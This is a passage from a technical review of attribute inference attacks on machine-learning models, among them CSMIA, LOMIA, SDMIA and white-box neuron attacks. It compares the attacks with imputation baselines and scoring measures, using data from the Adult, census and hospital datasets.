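The best-informed attacker identified the most patients but gained nothing from the model, while the attacker with only 50 records gained nine percentage points from it. The quality of the attacker's data also matters. Kabir and colleagues report that imputation does much worse when that data comes from a different distribution than the training data, and that existing attribute inference attacks then outperform it.

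An auditor who wants to know how much an attacker could learn in total should therefore assume the attacker is well informed. To find out how much the model itself contributes, the auditor should also test attackers who have few records, or records from a somewhat different population.

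## Attacks that need less prior knowledge

The Fredrikson attack rarely guesses an uncommon value, because the prior usually outweighs the evidence from the model's output. Mehnaz and colleagues designed two attacks that use neither priors nor a published confusion matrix. CSMIA uses the model's confidence scores, and LOMIA uses only its predicted labels. In both, the attacker still tries each possible value of the sensitive attribute and compares the model's predictions with the true label.

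### The confidence-based attack

The CSMIA attacker queries the model once for each candidate value and notes the predicted label and its confidence score. His guess then depends on how many candidates produce the true label:

- If only one does, he chooses it. The model saw the person's real record during training, so it is more likely to be right when he fills in the real value.
- If several do, he chooses the one with the highest confidence, because the model should be surest about the record it has already seen.
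- If none does, he chooses the one with the lowest confidence. The real value should make the model less sure of a wrong answer.

This reasoning assumes that the model responds differently to records it was trained on. But Mehnaz and colleagues found their attacks equally effective on people outside the training data, so most of the signal must come from the general relationship between the attributes and the label.

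For a model with two labels whose confidence scores add up to 100%, the three cases reduce to choosing the value that gives the true label the highest confidence. In the third case, for example, the value that gives the wrong label the lowest confidence also gives the true label the highest. CSMIA is then the Fredrikson score with the error term replaced by the model's confidence in the true label, and with every candidate value treated as equally common. The attacker no longer needs to know the prior because the attack in effect assumes a flat one.

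With three or more labels, the rule for the third case can pick the worse candidate. Suppose a respondent's true label is "not too happy", and the model returns these scores:

| Film answer | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| No | 15% | 55% | 30% |

Both predictions are wrong, so CSMIA picks "yes", which has the lower confidence score (50% against 55%), even though "no" makes the true label six times as likely. If the service returns a score for every label, the attacker would do better comparing the scores in the last column.

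### The label-only attack

Some services return no confidence scores, and others round them or add noise to protect privacy. LOMIA works without them, in three steps:

1. The attacker collects many training records, each complete except for the sensitive attribute, along with their true labels. He queries the model with every candidate value for each record.
2. He keeps the records for which exactly one value produces the true label, and treats that value as the person's real one.
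3. He trains a second model on these records to predict the sensitive attribute from the other attributes and the true label, and applies it to every target.

Some of the values he assigns in the second step are wrong, but he cannot tell which, so he trains on all of them. In the experiments, the second model was a decision forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

### One respondent under both attacks

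Suppose a 42-year-old respondent with two children reports an unhappy marriage, and 20% of all respondents have watched an X-rated film. A model with the labels "happy" and "unhappy" returns "unhappy" with 70% confidence if the attacker enters "yes" for films, and with 60% confidence if he enters "no".

Both values produce the true label, so CSMIA compares the confidence scores and guesses "yes". The Fredrikson attack gets the same predicted label for both values, so it relies on the prior and guesses "no".

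LOMIA cannot use this respondent's record to train the second model, because more than one value gives the true label. Suppose that 20 other records qualify:

| True label | Only "yes" gives the true label | Only "no" gives the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 6 | 2 |
| Happy | 1 | 11 |

A second model that takes only the label as input learns to predict "yes" for unhappy respondents, including this one, because six of the eight have that value.

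Both new attacks guess "yes", which is probably wrong. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities and the 20% prior holds for people like her, weighting each score by its prior gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "yes" and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "no", so the probability of "yes" is only 23%. Ignoring the prior lets an attacker find people with a rare value, but it also wrongly assigns that value to many others.

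### What each attack requires

| Requirement | Fredrikson attack | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence scores | No | Yes | No |
| Possible values of the sensitive attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The target's other attributes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The target's true label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other training records with their true labels | No | No | Yes, many |
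| Marginal prior of the sensitive attribute | Yes | No | No |
| Confusion matrix | Yes | No | Indirectly |

The last entry for LOMIA follows Mehnaz and colleagues, who reason that an attacker with the true labels of all the training records indirectly knows the confusion matrix. However, the attacker could not calculate it exactly, because he would need the sensitive value he is trying to find to know what the model predicts for a person's real record. On the Adult tree, which predicts income, he would know the prediction only for the 74% of people for whom marital status does not change it.

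LOMIA doesn't use the matrix, so its harder requirement in practice is the collection of records. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) notes that CSMIA needs non-sensitive attributes only for the person being targeted, whereas LOMIA needs them for everyone in the target dataset, which for the Adult tree meant 35,222 people. A spouse or pharmacist who knows one person well could carry out CSMIA but not LOMIA, while an organisation with a large customer file could carry out either.

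### Age groups in the steak survey

In the steak survey, the attacker had to place 331 people in one of four age groups. CSMIA was right 47.1% of the time and LOMIA 40.2%, compared with 28.1% for always guessing the largest group. These averages combine two very different sets of people:

| Method | The 75 people for whom one age group alone gives the true label | The other 256 | All 331 |
|---|---|---|---|
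| CSMIA | 72 right (96%) | 84 right (33%) | 156 right (47.1%) |
| LOMIA | 72 right (96%) | 61 right (24%) | 133 right (40.2%) |
| Always guessing 30–44 | 23 right (31%) | 70 right (27%) | 93 right (28.1%) |

LOMIA's entire advantage came from the 75 people whose records it used to train the second model. For everyone else, it did worse than always guessing 30–44. Combining the 72 correct guesses with the majority guess for everyone else would have given 43%, so the second model made the attack weaker. CSMIA did slightly better than the majority guess on the remaining records, which suggests that the confidence scores contained a little extra information.

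The 96% also depends on an unusual model, a tree that had largely memorised its training records. Mehnaz and colleagues considered the survey too small to set any records aside, so the result does not show how well the attack would work on people outside the training data.

### When the assigned values are wrong

The assigned values were much less accurate on the two larger datasets:

| Model | Records for which one value alone gives the true label | Assigned value correct |
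|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, decision tree | 2,387 | 1,555 (65%) |
| Marriage survey, neural network | 1,011 | 564 (56%) |
| Adult, decision tree | 9,263 | 7,254 (78%) |
| Adult, neural network | 9,960 | 7,430 (75%) |

For the marriage survey's tree, 65% is worse than the 85% that LOMIA would have got right by assigning "no" to everyone, since 2,034 of the 2,387 people had answered "no" about films. LOMIA trained its second model on the values it had assigned to these people and guessed "yes" for 8,435 of the 15,235 respondents. Of those guesses, 21% were right, barely more than the 20% of all respondents who had answered "yes".

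CSMIA's results can be broken down by case, which tests the reasoning behind each rule. The table compares how often its "yes" or "married" guesses were right with how common that value was among the same people:

| Values that give the true label | Survey tree: "yes" guesses right | Share who answered "yes" | Adult tree: "married" guesses right | Share married |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 219 of 917 (24%) | 15% | 3,788 of 4,299 (88%) | 57% |
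| Both | 661 of 3,070 (22%) | 20% | 1,375 of 1,831 (75%) | 39% |
| Neither | 610 of 1,876 (33%) | 23% | 2,501 of 2,778 (90%) | 88% |

The rule for a single matching value raised the attacker's precision well above the base rate on both models. When both values matched, confidence scores helped on the Adult tree but barely helped on the survey tree. The attack contributed little to the 90% precision in the last row, because 88% of those people were married.

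Over the whole Adult dataset, CSMIA and LOMIA were each right about 70% of the time, compared with 61% for the Fredrikson attack on the same tree. Mehnaz and colleagues concluded from the similar totals that the label-only attack (LOMIA) performs about as well as the confidence-based one (CSMIA).

### Targets with missing attributes

An attacker who does not know one of the target's non-sensitive attributes can extend CSMIA by trying every possible value of that attribute. For each candidate value of the sensitive attribute, he counts how many of the completed records the model classifies correctly, and chooses the candidate with the highest count. If candidates tie, he chooses the one with the largest total confidence in the correct predictions. If the model misclassifies every record, he chooses the candidate with the smallest total confidence in the wrong predictions.

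This method gives every possible value of the missing attribute the same weight, so a rare occupation counts as much as a common one. In tests on the Adult tree, accuracy hardly changed when one or two attributes were missing, although each missing attribute multiplied the number of queries.

LOMIA needs no extra queries when the target's record is incomplete. The attacker enters what he knows about the target into the second model. When a tree in that model reaches a split on a missing attribute, it stops there and returns the most likely answer. Mehnaz and colleagues removed nine attributes from the Adult targets' records one after another, including sex, race, occupation, education and working hours, and the attack barely weakened. The attacker still built the second model from complete records, so the test covers only gaps in the target's record.

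The attack did not need these attributes because it had hardly used them. Income, the true label, accounted for 90.4% of the weight in the second model, and the attacker knew it throughout. When the model under attack was a neural network, income accounted for 100% of the weight, so without it the second model would have made the same prediction for everyone.

Income dominates because of how LOMIA selects its training records. If changing "single" to "married" makes the model predict a higher income, qualifying records of high earners are always assigned "married" and those of low earners "single". On the Adult tree, 4,273 of the 4,299 people assigned "married" earned more than $50,000. The second model therefore learns to predict marital status from income, labeling high earners "married" and low earners "single".

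The real data confirm this. *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information* (Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz, 2023) reports that 7,565 of the married people in the training data and 1,208 of the single ones had high incomes. The simple rule would be right about 7,565 married and 17,121 single people. LOMIA's results against the neural network were exactly the same. Against the decision tree, its guesses differed from the rule's for only 126 of the 35,222 people.

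LOMIA therefore does tolerate missing attributes, but this result is easy to misread. An attacker who knows only someone's income can guess their marital status as well as one with a nearly complete record, because neither learns much about that particular person. The attacker learns from the model the direction of the relationship between income and marriage, which he might have guessed without it.

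Incomplete records reduced the attacks' accuracy more in the steak survey. An attacker who did not know whether people drank alcohol left that field blank, which BigML's models allow. CSMIA's accuracy at inferring age groups fell from 47.1% to 44.7%, and LOMIA's from 40.2% to 38.1%.

### Replacing real records with random ones

If the second model learns only a simple rule, the attacker may not need thousands of real records to train it. Dibbo and colleagues replace them with invented ones in an attack called SDMIA. The attacker needs to know only the possible values of every attribute, and builds his training data as follows:

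1. He fills in the non-sensitive attributes at random and queries the model with each value of the sensitive attribute.
2. If every value produces a different label, he keeps all the completed records, each with the label that the model predicted. Otherwise he discards them.
3. He changes some of the non-sensitive attributes at random and repeats the process. After a long run of failures he changes fewer attributes at a time, which keeps the search close to the records that have worked.

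The attacker then trains a second model to predict the sensitive value from the other attributes and the label. The model under attack must have at least as many labels as the sensitive attribute has values. Otherwise, two values would always share a label, and the attacker would never keep a record.

On the Adult tree, SDMIA's guesses produced exactly the same totals as the income rule, whether the attacker made as many queries as LOMIA requires or half as many. SDMIA also nearly matched LOMIA on a survey of young Americans, where the model predicted how people rated their lives and the attacker tried to infer whether they had used marijuana. About 25% of the "yes" guesses were right under either attack, while 19% of all respondents had used it. SDMIA failed on the steak survey's tree, where it classed 26% of the drinkers as non-drinkers but only 12% of the actual non-drinkers.

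Dibbo and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing nothing about individual training records, which is true only while he builds the second model. To attack a particular person, he must enter what he knows about that person, including the label. The Adult totals match people's real incomes, so in that test he effectively had his targets' true labels. SDMIA removes the need for other people's records, but it still requires information about the target.

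### Requirements dropped in 2025 and 2026

An attacker with no outside data also can't directly tell which of his guesses to trust, because he has no people with known sensitive values on whom to test his method. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz avoid the need for such data by using confidence scores to find the groups in which the attack works best.

For each record in a group, such as people in one occupation, the attacker plots a point showing the model's confidence with "married" filled in and with "single" filled in. He uses only records for which both predictions are correct. He then fits one line through the points for high earners and another through those for low earners, and measures the angle between them. A wide angle indicates that marital status and income are strongly related in that group, so a guess based on income is more likely to be right. On the Adult data, LOMIA's accuracy was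 70.6% overall and 81.7% in the occupations the attacker selected by this measure, which covered about a tenth of the people.

The attacker still needs records and true labels for many members of each group. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues drop that requirement as well in their 2026 work on individual records. The attacker creates artificial neighbours by making small random changes to the target's known attributes, labels them with the model's predictions, and measures the angle among them. Among the quarter of Adult records with the widest angles, CSMIA and LOMIA were each right about 83% of the time. An attacker interested in a single person can therefore estimate whether his guess is reliable, although he must still know the rest of that person's record.

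The attack by Jin and colleagues does not require the target's true label. The attacker sees the model's prediction for the target, tries each possible value of the hidden attribute, and rules out every value that produces a different prediction. If the attacker's other details about the target are correct and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the real value must be among those that remain. This resembles the 2014 algorithm for a model that never errs, but here the model's mistakes do not matter because the attacker matches the model's output rather than the real outcome, so the attacker needs no confusion matrix either.

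However, the attack may leave a wide range of possible values. In a test with a continuous attribute, the remaining interval had a median length of 23.5. The attacker also has to see the person's actual prediction, which might be harder to obtain than the true label. A pharmacist, for example, knows which dose a patient takes but may never have seen a dosing model's recommendation.

Other attacks require less knowledge of the person but more access to the model. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) considers an attacker who knows only part of a record and wants to know whether that combination of values appears in the training data. The attacker needs full white-box access and complete sample records from the same distribution, and a positive result does not by itself reveal the missing attributes.

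Reconstruction attacks on random forests can begin without any part of the target record. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how Ferry and colleagues rebuilt training datasets exactly or almost exactly in some realistic settings. The attacker treats every value in the dataset as an unknown, along with the number of times each record appears in each tree's resample. A solver then searches for the most probable dataset that fits all the trees' paths and published counts.

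The original method assumes that the attacker knows the number of training records. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) drops this requirement too. In most of its tests, the solver still found a dataset consistent with the forest within the two-hour limit. The errors were similar to those when the number was known, but the search took more computation.

A rebuilt dataset has no names, so the attacker still needs to know enough about a person to recognise the right row. If he does, he is in a similar position to an attacker who holds the de-identified records from the warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues. In a test in Lantz's dissertation, an attacker with those records guessed one gene correctly for at least 97% of the training patients. The forest attack requires white-box access, so a service that offers only predictions does not expose its training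 data to it.

*Taipan* needs no access to the model. It attacks graph data, such as a social network. The attacker trains on a separate graph that includes sensitive attributes, then adapts what he has learned to a target graph whose owner has removed them. The two graphs need not come from the same distribution. Since the attacker never queries a model, he cannot be stopped by query limits or detected by monitoring. However, he needs the sensitive attributes of the separate graph, which neither CSMIA nor LOMIA requires. His success shows how much the published data reveals, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it.

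## Scoring the attack against guesses made without the model

An attacker who wants high accuracy on the marriage survey should ignore the model. If he answers "no" for all 15,235 training members, he is right 80.2% of the time, and none of the three attacks that Mehnaz and colleagues ran on the survey's decision tree did as well. Other measures rank the same guesses differently:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | G-mean | MCC |
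|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80.2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 19.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 28.4% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Fredrikson attack | 77.7% | 7.2% | 20.4% | 0.003 |
| CSMIA | 61.3% | 33.6% | 56.3% | 0.11 |
| LOMIA | 48.2% | 31.1% | 51.9% | 0.04 |

### Accuracy, F1 and two alternatives

Always guessing "no" identifies none of the people who answered "yes", but its accuracy is high here because four out of five respondents answered "no". CSMIA, which compares the model's confidence scores, found 1,490 of the 3,017 people who had answered "yes". It also assigned "yes" to 4,373 people who had answered "no", so its accuracy is 19 percentage points lower than that of always guessing "no".

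F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The result is low if either part is low, so always answering "no" scores zero. Always answering "yes" has a recall of 100%, and its precision is the share of people who have the value. On the survey this scores 33.1%, which is better than LOMIA, the label-only attack, and half a point behind CSMIA. This strategy does better when the value is more common. On the Adult census data, calling everybody married scores 65%, against 59% for CSMIA and LOMIA. In the steak survey, calling everybody a drinker scores 89%, against 64% for CSMIA and 79% for LOMIA.

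Mehnaz and colleagues therefore add two measures that take account of correct "no" guesses as well. The earlier example of 100 respondents shows how they work:

| Real answer | Guessed "yes" | Guessed "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

G-mean is the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of real "no" answers that the attacker gets right. Recall is 8/20, or 40%, and specificity is 78/80, or 97.5%, so G-mean is √(0.40 × 0.975) = 62%. Guessing the same answer for everybody makes either recall or specificity zero, so G-mean is also zero. Guessing "yes" at random with probability q gives a G-mean of √(q(1 − q)), which never exceeds 50%.

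The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the guesses and the real answers. It multiplies the two counts of correct guesses, subtracts the product of the two counts of mistakes, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

MCC = (8 × 78 − 2 × 12) / √(10 × 90 × 20 × 80) = 600 / 1,200 = 0.5

A perfect attacker scores 1, one who is always wrong scores −1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. The formula gives 0/0 for a constant guess, which by convention also counts as 0. Neither measure changes if "no" is treated as the positive value instead of "yes", but F1 can change a lot.

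Measured by MCC, the Fredrikson attack did no better than chance on the survey tree, and CSMIA did only slightly better. On the Adult tree, the Fredrikson attack scored 0.30 and CSMIA scored 0.44.

G-mean is harder to interpret because it penalises an attacker who rarely guesses the sensitive value. The Fredrikson attack on the Adult tree was correct for 88% of the people it called married, but it found only 22% of all married people. Its G-mean is 46.7%, below that of a coin toss. The white-box attack of 2015 exposed about 22 respondents to the marriage survey with no false positives, yet its G-mean is about 8% and its MCC is about 0.07. Both measures average over everybody in the dataset, so they can't show that an attack is nearly useless against most people but reliable against a few.

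### Precision among the most confident guesses

Jayaraman and Evans argue that privacy depends most on whether an attacker can confidently identify some people with a rare value of the hidden attribute. In *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, a summary of their study, Jayaraman adds that identifying someone as Hispanic does not carry the same risk as identifying someone as non-Hispanic, although both count equally toward accuracy.

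Their measure works with any attack that produces a score. The attacker scores each person on a list of candidates for the sensitive value and keeps the k people with the highest scores. The measure is precision, the fraction of those k people who have the sensitive value. In their hospital tests, the list has 10,000 patients, of whom about 28% are Hispanic, and k is usually 100. Picking 100 patients at random would give a precision of about 0.28 on average.

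This measure suits an attacker who wants to find any people with the value. It is less informative about the danger to a particular patient, because even if 62 of the 100 names are correct, the attacker has found only about 2% of the 2,800 Hispanic patients on the list.

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, try to combine the two considerations. Their setting is anonymised data, where the attacker has an altered version of the records instead of a trained model, but the scoring problem is the same. They object to F1 because it treats an attacker with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 exactly like one with a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Both score 0.18, though the former knows the truth about a tenth of the people and the latter is wrong nine times out of ten. They propose a precision-recall coefficient:

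PRC = P × [1 − (log₁₀ R / log₁₀ R_min)^α]

Here R is the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a guess instead of abstaining. Francis and Wagner call this recall, although it is not the share of real "yes" answers found. When R is below a floor, R_min, the score is just R, regardless of precision. α controls how quickly the score falls as R approaches that floor. With their example settings, α = 3 and R_min = 0.0001, the attacker with perfect precision on a tenth of the people scores 0.98 and the other attacker scores 0.10.

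If a "no" guess counts as an abstention, the same formula gives about 0.6 for the 2015 white-box attack on the marriage survey and 0.3 for the black-box attack. G-mean reverses the ranking, with 8% for the white-box attack and 10% for the black-box attack. Choosing the formula's settings still requires a judgement about attackers. Francis and Wagner think that hardly anyone would bother with an attack that works on one person in a thousand. That is plausible for an attacker with one particular target, but less so for a blackmailer who would be satisfied with any 22 names.

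### Choosing the baseline

These measures show whether the model helped only when the attack is compared with guesses made without it. Some of these guesses make for a more demanding comparison than others. A random guess uses no information about the population. The majority guess uses only the knowledge of which value is most common. Imputation uses data on other people to learn how the hidden attribute relates to the known ones, then predicts it for the target.

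Francis and Wagner illustrate the difference with an attacker who infers people's sex from a table of professions. Suppose he guesses "male" for every construction worker and is right about 98% of them. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone could have done as well without the table, even though comparing his accuracy with a coin toss would suggest that the table revealed their sex.

The US Census Bureau ran into this problem with its 2010 census. In 2021, during a lawsuit, the Bureau's John Abowd argued that the published tables left people highly vulnerable because an attacker could use them to infer race and ethnicity from age, sex and home block. According to Francis and Wagner, Francis showed a year later that assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their block gave better precision and recall than the attack. In 2023 the Bureau set aside the people who belonged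 to their block's majority and compared guesses about the rest with random draws. It still found an attack that was right 95% of the time, but only for 0.3% of the population.

Francis and Wagner make a similar complaint about the 2014 warfarin study, in which the attack gained 22 percentage points over the majority guess for VKORC1. They would use the attack's success on patients outside the training data as the baseline, which leaves a gain of 3 points. They conclude that the 2014 study was wrong about the model's risk. Their conclusion follows only if an inference about someone outside the training data does not count as a harm.

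Other recent work on data releases also uses the more demanding comparison. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) holds that an attribute inference test should measure the signal added by the released data, not how predictable the attribute is in the population. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which attacks synthetic records, trains its baseline on a separate sample from the same population. The attacker never sees this sample, but the auditor needs it to measure how much of the attacker's success is ordinary imputation.

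Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks only with the majority guess and random guessing. From this they concluded that releasing the Adult models would give an attacker a significant advantage in learning people's marital status.

### Model-based attacks against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans tested such claims against imputation in 2022. They assembled two datasets large enough to supply a training set and still leave thousands of other records for the attacker:

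- Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. The model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.
- Census19 contains 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census survey. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year.

For each dataset, they trained a neural network on 50,000 records. They trained a second network, the imputer, on the attacker's own records to predict the hidden attribute, and compared the imputer with four black-box attacks. The attack by Yeom and colleagues fills in each possible value, tests whether the completed record looks like a training record, and picks the most common value among those that pass. CSMIA works as described earlier. CAI, a simplification of the Yeom attack, picks the value that gives the true label the highest confidence. WCAI multiplies that confidence by the imputer's probability for the value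 and picks the value with the highest product.

Jayaraman and Evans report these accuracies:

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Texas: gender | Texas: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| CAI | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| WCAI | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

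An attack that ignores how common each value is can do worse than random guessing, as the 6% for race shows. The attribute has seven values, so picking one at random would be right 14% of the time. CSMIA and CAI must have assigned rare values to many people from the 78% majority.

Jayaraman and Evans write that imputation outperforms the Yeom attack, CAI and CSMIA. Their table supports this in three columns, but CAI and CSMIA beat imputation by four points for gender in the census data. WCAI beats imputation in every column by one to five points, with standard deviations below one point. They regard WCAI and imputation as similar and conclude that the attack's success comes mainly from imputation. That conclusion is fair, but the model-based part of the attack does seem to add something.

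Some of that addition may come from the true label rather than the model. CAI and WCAI both use the target's label, whereas the study's imputation formula conditions only on the other known attributes. An imputer that also had each person's income or surgical procedure might have done as well as the attacks.

The Fredrikson attack is not in the table. Jayaraman and Evans instead included CSMIA, which Mehnaz and colleagues had found to be stronger. But CSMIA is not more accurate when one value dominates, as the marriage survey shows. With a 78% majority for race, the Fredrikson attack would probably have stayed close to the majority guess and avoided CSMIA's large drop in accuracy, without getting much information from the model either.

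### The hundred most confident guesses

The comparison is more revealing when the attacker has less data. The next table adds the white-box attack, and both attacks without imputation, to the earlier figures for the 100 patients whom each attacker considers most likely to be Hispanic:

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
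| Black-box attack combined with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack combined with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Black-box attack alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| White-box attack alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

In the combined attacks, a small decision tree learns how to weigh the imputer's probability and the score from the model. With 5,000 records, the three methods that use imputation are within each other's margins of error, so the model adds nothing measurable. In the black-box attack, the tree gave almost no weight to the model's confidence.

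For an attacker with 50 records, adding the black-box attack to imputation raised the score from 0.24 to 0.33, a gain outside the margin of error. But imputation from those records did worse than picking patients at random, so the combined attack is only five points above chance. The result also depends on which records the attacker has. With 50 records from the seven largest hospitals, imputation alone reached 0.40.

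On its own, the black-box attack did no better than chance. It ranks patients by the model's confidence in their true surgical procedure when "Hispanic" is filled in, so a patient whose procedure is easy to predict gets a high score regardless of ethnicity. The attacker could correct for this by dividing by the confidence when "non-Hispanic" is filled in, but none of the black-box attacks in this ranking test does so. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this score than against black-box attacks in general.

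### The white-box neuron attack

The white-box attack looks inside the neural network. A network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The attacker needs a set of records for which he knows the sensitive attribute, and proceeds as follows:

1. He sets the ethnicity in all of his records to "Hispanic", whatever it really is, and runs them through the network.
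2. For each neuron, he calculates how strongly its activation correlates with the patient's real ethnicity.
3. He keeps the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
4. He fills in "Hispanic" for each target, takes the average activation of those ten neurons, weighted by their correlations, and ranks the targets by the result.

In the hospital model, the best neuron had a correlation of 0.39 with Hispanic ethnicity, and the top ten averaged more than 0.27. Jayaraman and Evans also tried 1, 2, 5 and 100 neurons, and ten worked best.

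Because every record has the same ethnicity filled in, differences in activation can come only from the other attributes. The neurons respond to combinations of these attributes, such as age, diagnosis and hospital charges, that are more common among Hispanic patients. The attack is thus a kind of imputation, except that the network has already extracted useful combinations from 50,000 training records. The attacker uses his own records only to choose ten neurons and their weights, which explains why 50 records worked nearly as well as 5,000. The attack does not use the target's true label.

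The neuron attack improves considerably on imputation when the attacker has little data. With 500 hospital records, the neuron attack alone had a precision of 0.52, compared with 0.39 for imputation. In the census data, where the attacker tries to identify the people who are Asian (about 6% of the total), the figures were 0.82 and 0.25. With 5,000 records, imputation was more precise than the neuron attack in both datasets, at 0.62 against 0.49 for the hospitals and 0.91 against 0.85 for the census.

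Unrepresentative data also weakened imputation more than the neuron attack. An attacker with 5,000 records from the 266 smallest hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, had a precision of 0.44 with imputation and 0.49 with the neuron attack. With 500 census records from the least populated areas, precision was 0.46 with imputation and 0.85 with the neuron attack.

Even an attacker with 5,000 representative records could learn something new about a few patients. On average, 76 patients had a neuron score above 0.9 even though the imputer gave them less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. Imputation alone would have put all 76 in the majority group, but an attacker who trusted the neurons would have been wrong about half of them.

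*SoK* cites the 2022 study as evidence that attribute inference against trained models largely reduces to imputation. This describes the black-box results well. It also applies to white-box attacks in that they exploit patterns in the population, but the attacker may have no other way to learn them.

### A one-line rule for marital status

Mehnaz and colleagues did not test imputation on the Adult data, but they published enough counts to try a very simple version of it. They break down the results for the decision tree by income, which is the true label:

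| Income | Married | Single | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $50,000 | 7,565 | 1,208 | 8,773 |
| $50,000 or less | 9,328 | 17,121 | 26,449 |

The income rule that LOMIA in effect learned, "married" for high earners and "single" for everyone else, is right about 7,565 + 17,121 = 24,686 of the 35,222 people, and an attacker can apply it without the model. The same counts show how the attacks compare:

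| Method | Right among high earners | Right among the rest | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess ("single") | 1,208 | 17,121 | 18,329 (52.0%) |
| Fredrikson attack | 4,485 | 17,121 | 21,606 (61.3%) |
| Income rule | 7,565 | 17,121 | 24,686 (70.1%) |
| LOMIA | 7,595 | 17,111 | 24,706 (70.1%) |
| CSMIA | 7,604 | 17,145 | 24,749 (70.3%) |

CSMIA scores 18 percentage points higher than the majority guess but only 0.2 points higher than the income rule, a difference of 63 people. Anyone who knows that high earners are usually married can therefore get nearly all of the advantage that Mehnaz and colleagues attribute to the model's release.

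The Fredrikson attack does much worse than the rule because of the high earners. It guessed "single" for 4,500 of them, and 3,790 of those were married. When the tree's prediction does not change with marital status, the attack uses the overall prior, although 86% of high earners are married. The attacker knows each target's income, but the attack uses it only to evaluate the model's predictions, not to account for the marriage rate in that income bracket.

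The comparison covers the whole dataset, so an attack could still beat the rule by a wider margin in some groups and fall behind it in others.

### When the attacker's outside data is wrong

These comparisons don't account for the outside records that imputation requires, in which the sensitive attribute is filled in. CSMIA requires none. Kabir and colleagues (2025) distinguish "ideal" imputation, based on data with the same distribution as the training set, from "practical" imputation, based on data with a different one. They argue that only the practical kind is realistic, since an outsider could hardly obtain data that matches a private training set down to its subgroups. When Kabir and colleagues claimed in 2026 that existing attacks clearly outperform imputation, as mentioned earlier, they meant the practical kind.

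Their own figures are more mixed. The hidden attribute is marital status in the census and Adult data and the patient's sex in the Texas data:

| Test | CSMIA | LOMIA | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, 2025 | 62.6% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Texas-100X, 2025 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| Adult, 2025 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Census19, 2026 | 66.4% | 69.8% | not reported | 65.8% |
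| Texas-100X, 2026 | 68.6% | 70.4% | not reported | 69.0% |
| Adult, 2026 | 70.0% | 70.6% | not reported | 66.3% |

Practical imputation scores far below the attacks only in the 2025 test on Texas patients. In that year's test on census data, it scores slightly higher than both attacks. In 2026 it trails by at most 4.3 points, and it narrowly beats CSMIA on the Texas data.

The tests also suit CSMIA, which in effect assumes that every value of the hidden attribute is equally common. For the census and Texas data, the researchers sampled training sets in which the values were generally balanced, and in the Adult data they are nearly balanced. When Jayaraman and Evans tried CSMIA on an attribute with a 78% majority, it was right 6% of the time. For the 2026 tests, the researchers also fixed the strength of the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label at 0.4, a level at which both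 attacks were known to do well.

The practical imputer could have been better. In one experiment on the Adult data, the share of people with one marital status was 52% in the training set, and the researchers lowered it in the attacker's data in steps from 50% to 10%. At 20% or less, imputation did worse than CSMIA with any number of records up to 5,000. But an attacker who can look up the real share in a census table can reweight his records to match it. The income rule also beats the practical imputer on the same dataset, 70.1% to 65.1%, and discovering it takes very little data. An attacker with records of 51 high earners and 51 others, drawn at random from this population, would find the rule about 98 times out of 100 by picking the more common status in each group.

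Another experiment supports the reply better. Kabir and colleagues built 19 training sets from each of the two larger datasets, varying the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label, and left the attacker's outside data unchanged. On the census data, CSMIA and LOMIA became steadily more accurate as the correlation strengthened from 0.2 to 0.9, while imputation did not. The attacker could learn from the model about a pattern in the training set that his own data did not contain.

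The two sides also want different things from a baseline. Kabir and colleagues ask what a realistic outsider gains from the model, so they give the imputer imperfect data. Francis and Wagner say explicitly that their baseline is not meant to represent what a real attacker knows. It is an ideal predictor with access to all the original data except the target's own record, because they want to isolate what the release reveals about that one person. They express the result as an anonymity loss coefficient:

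loss = (PRC of the attack − PRC of the baseline) / (1 − PRC of the baseline)

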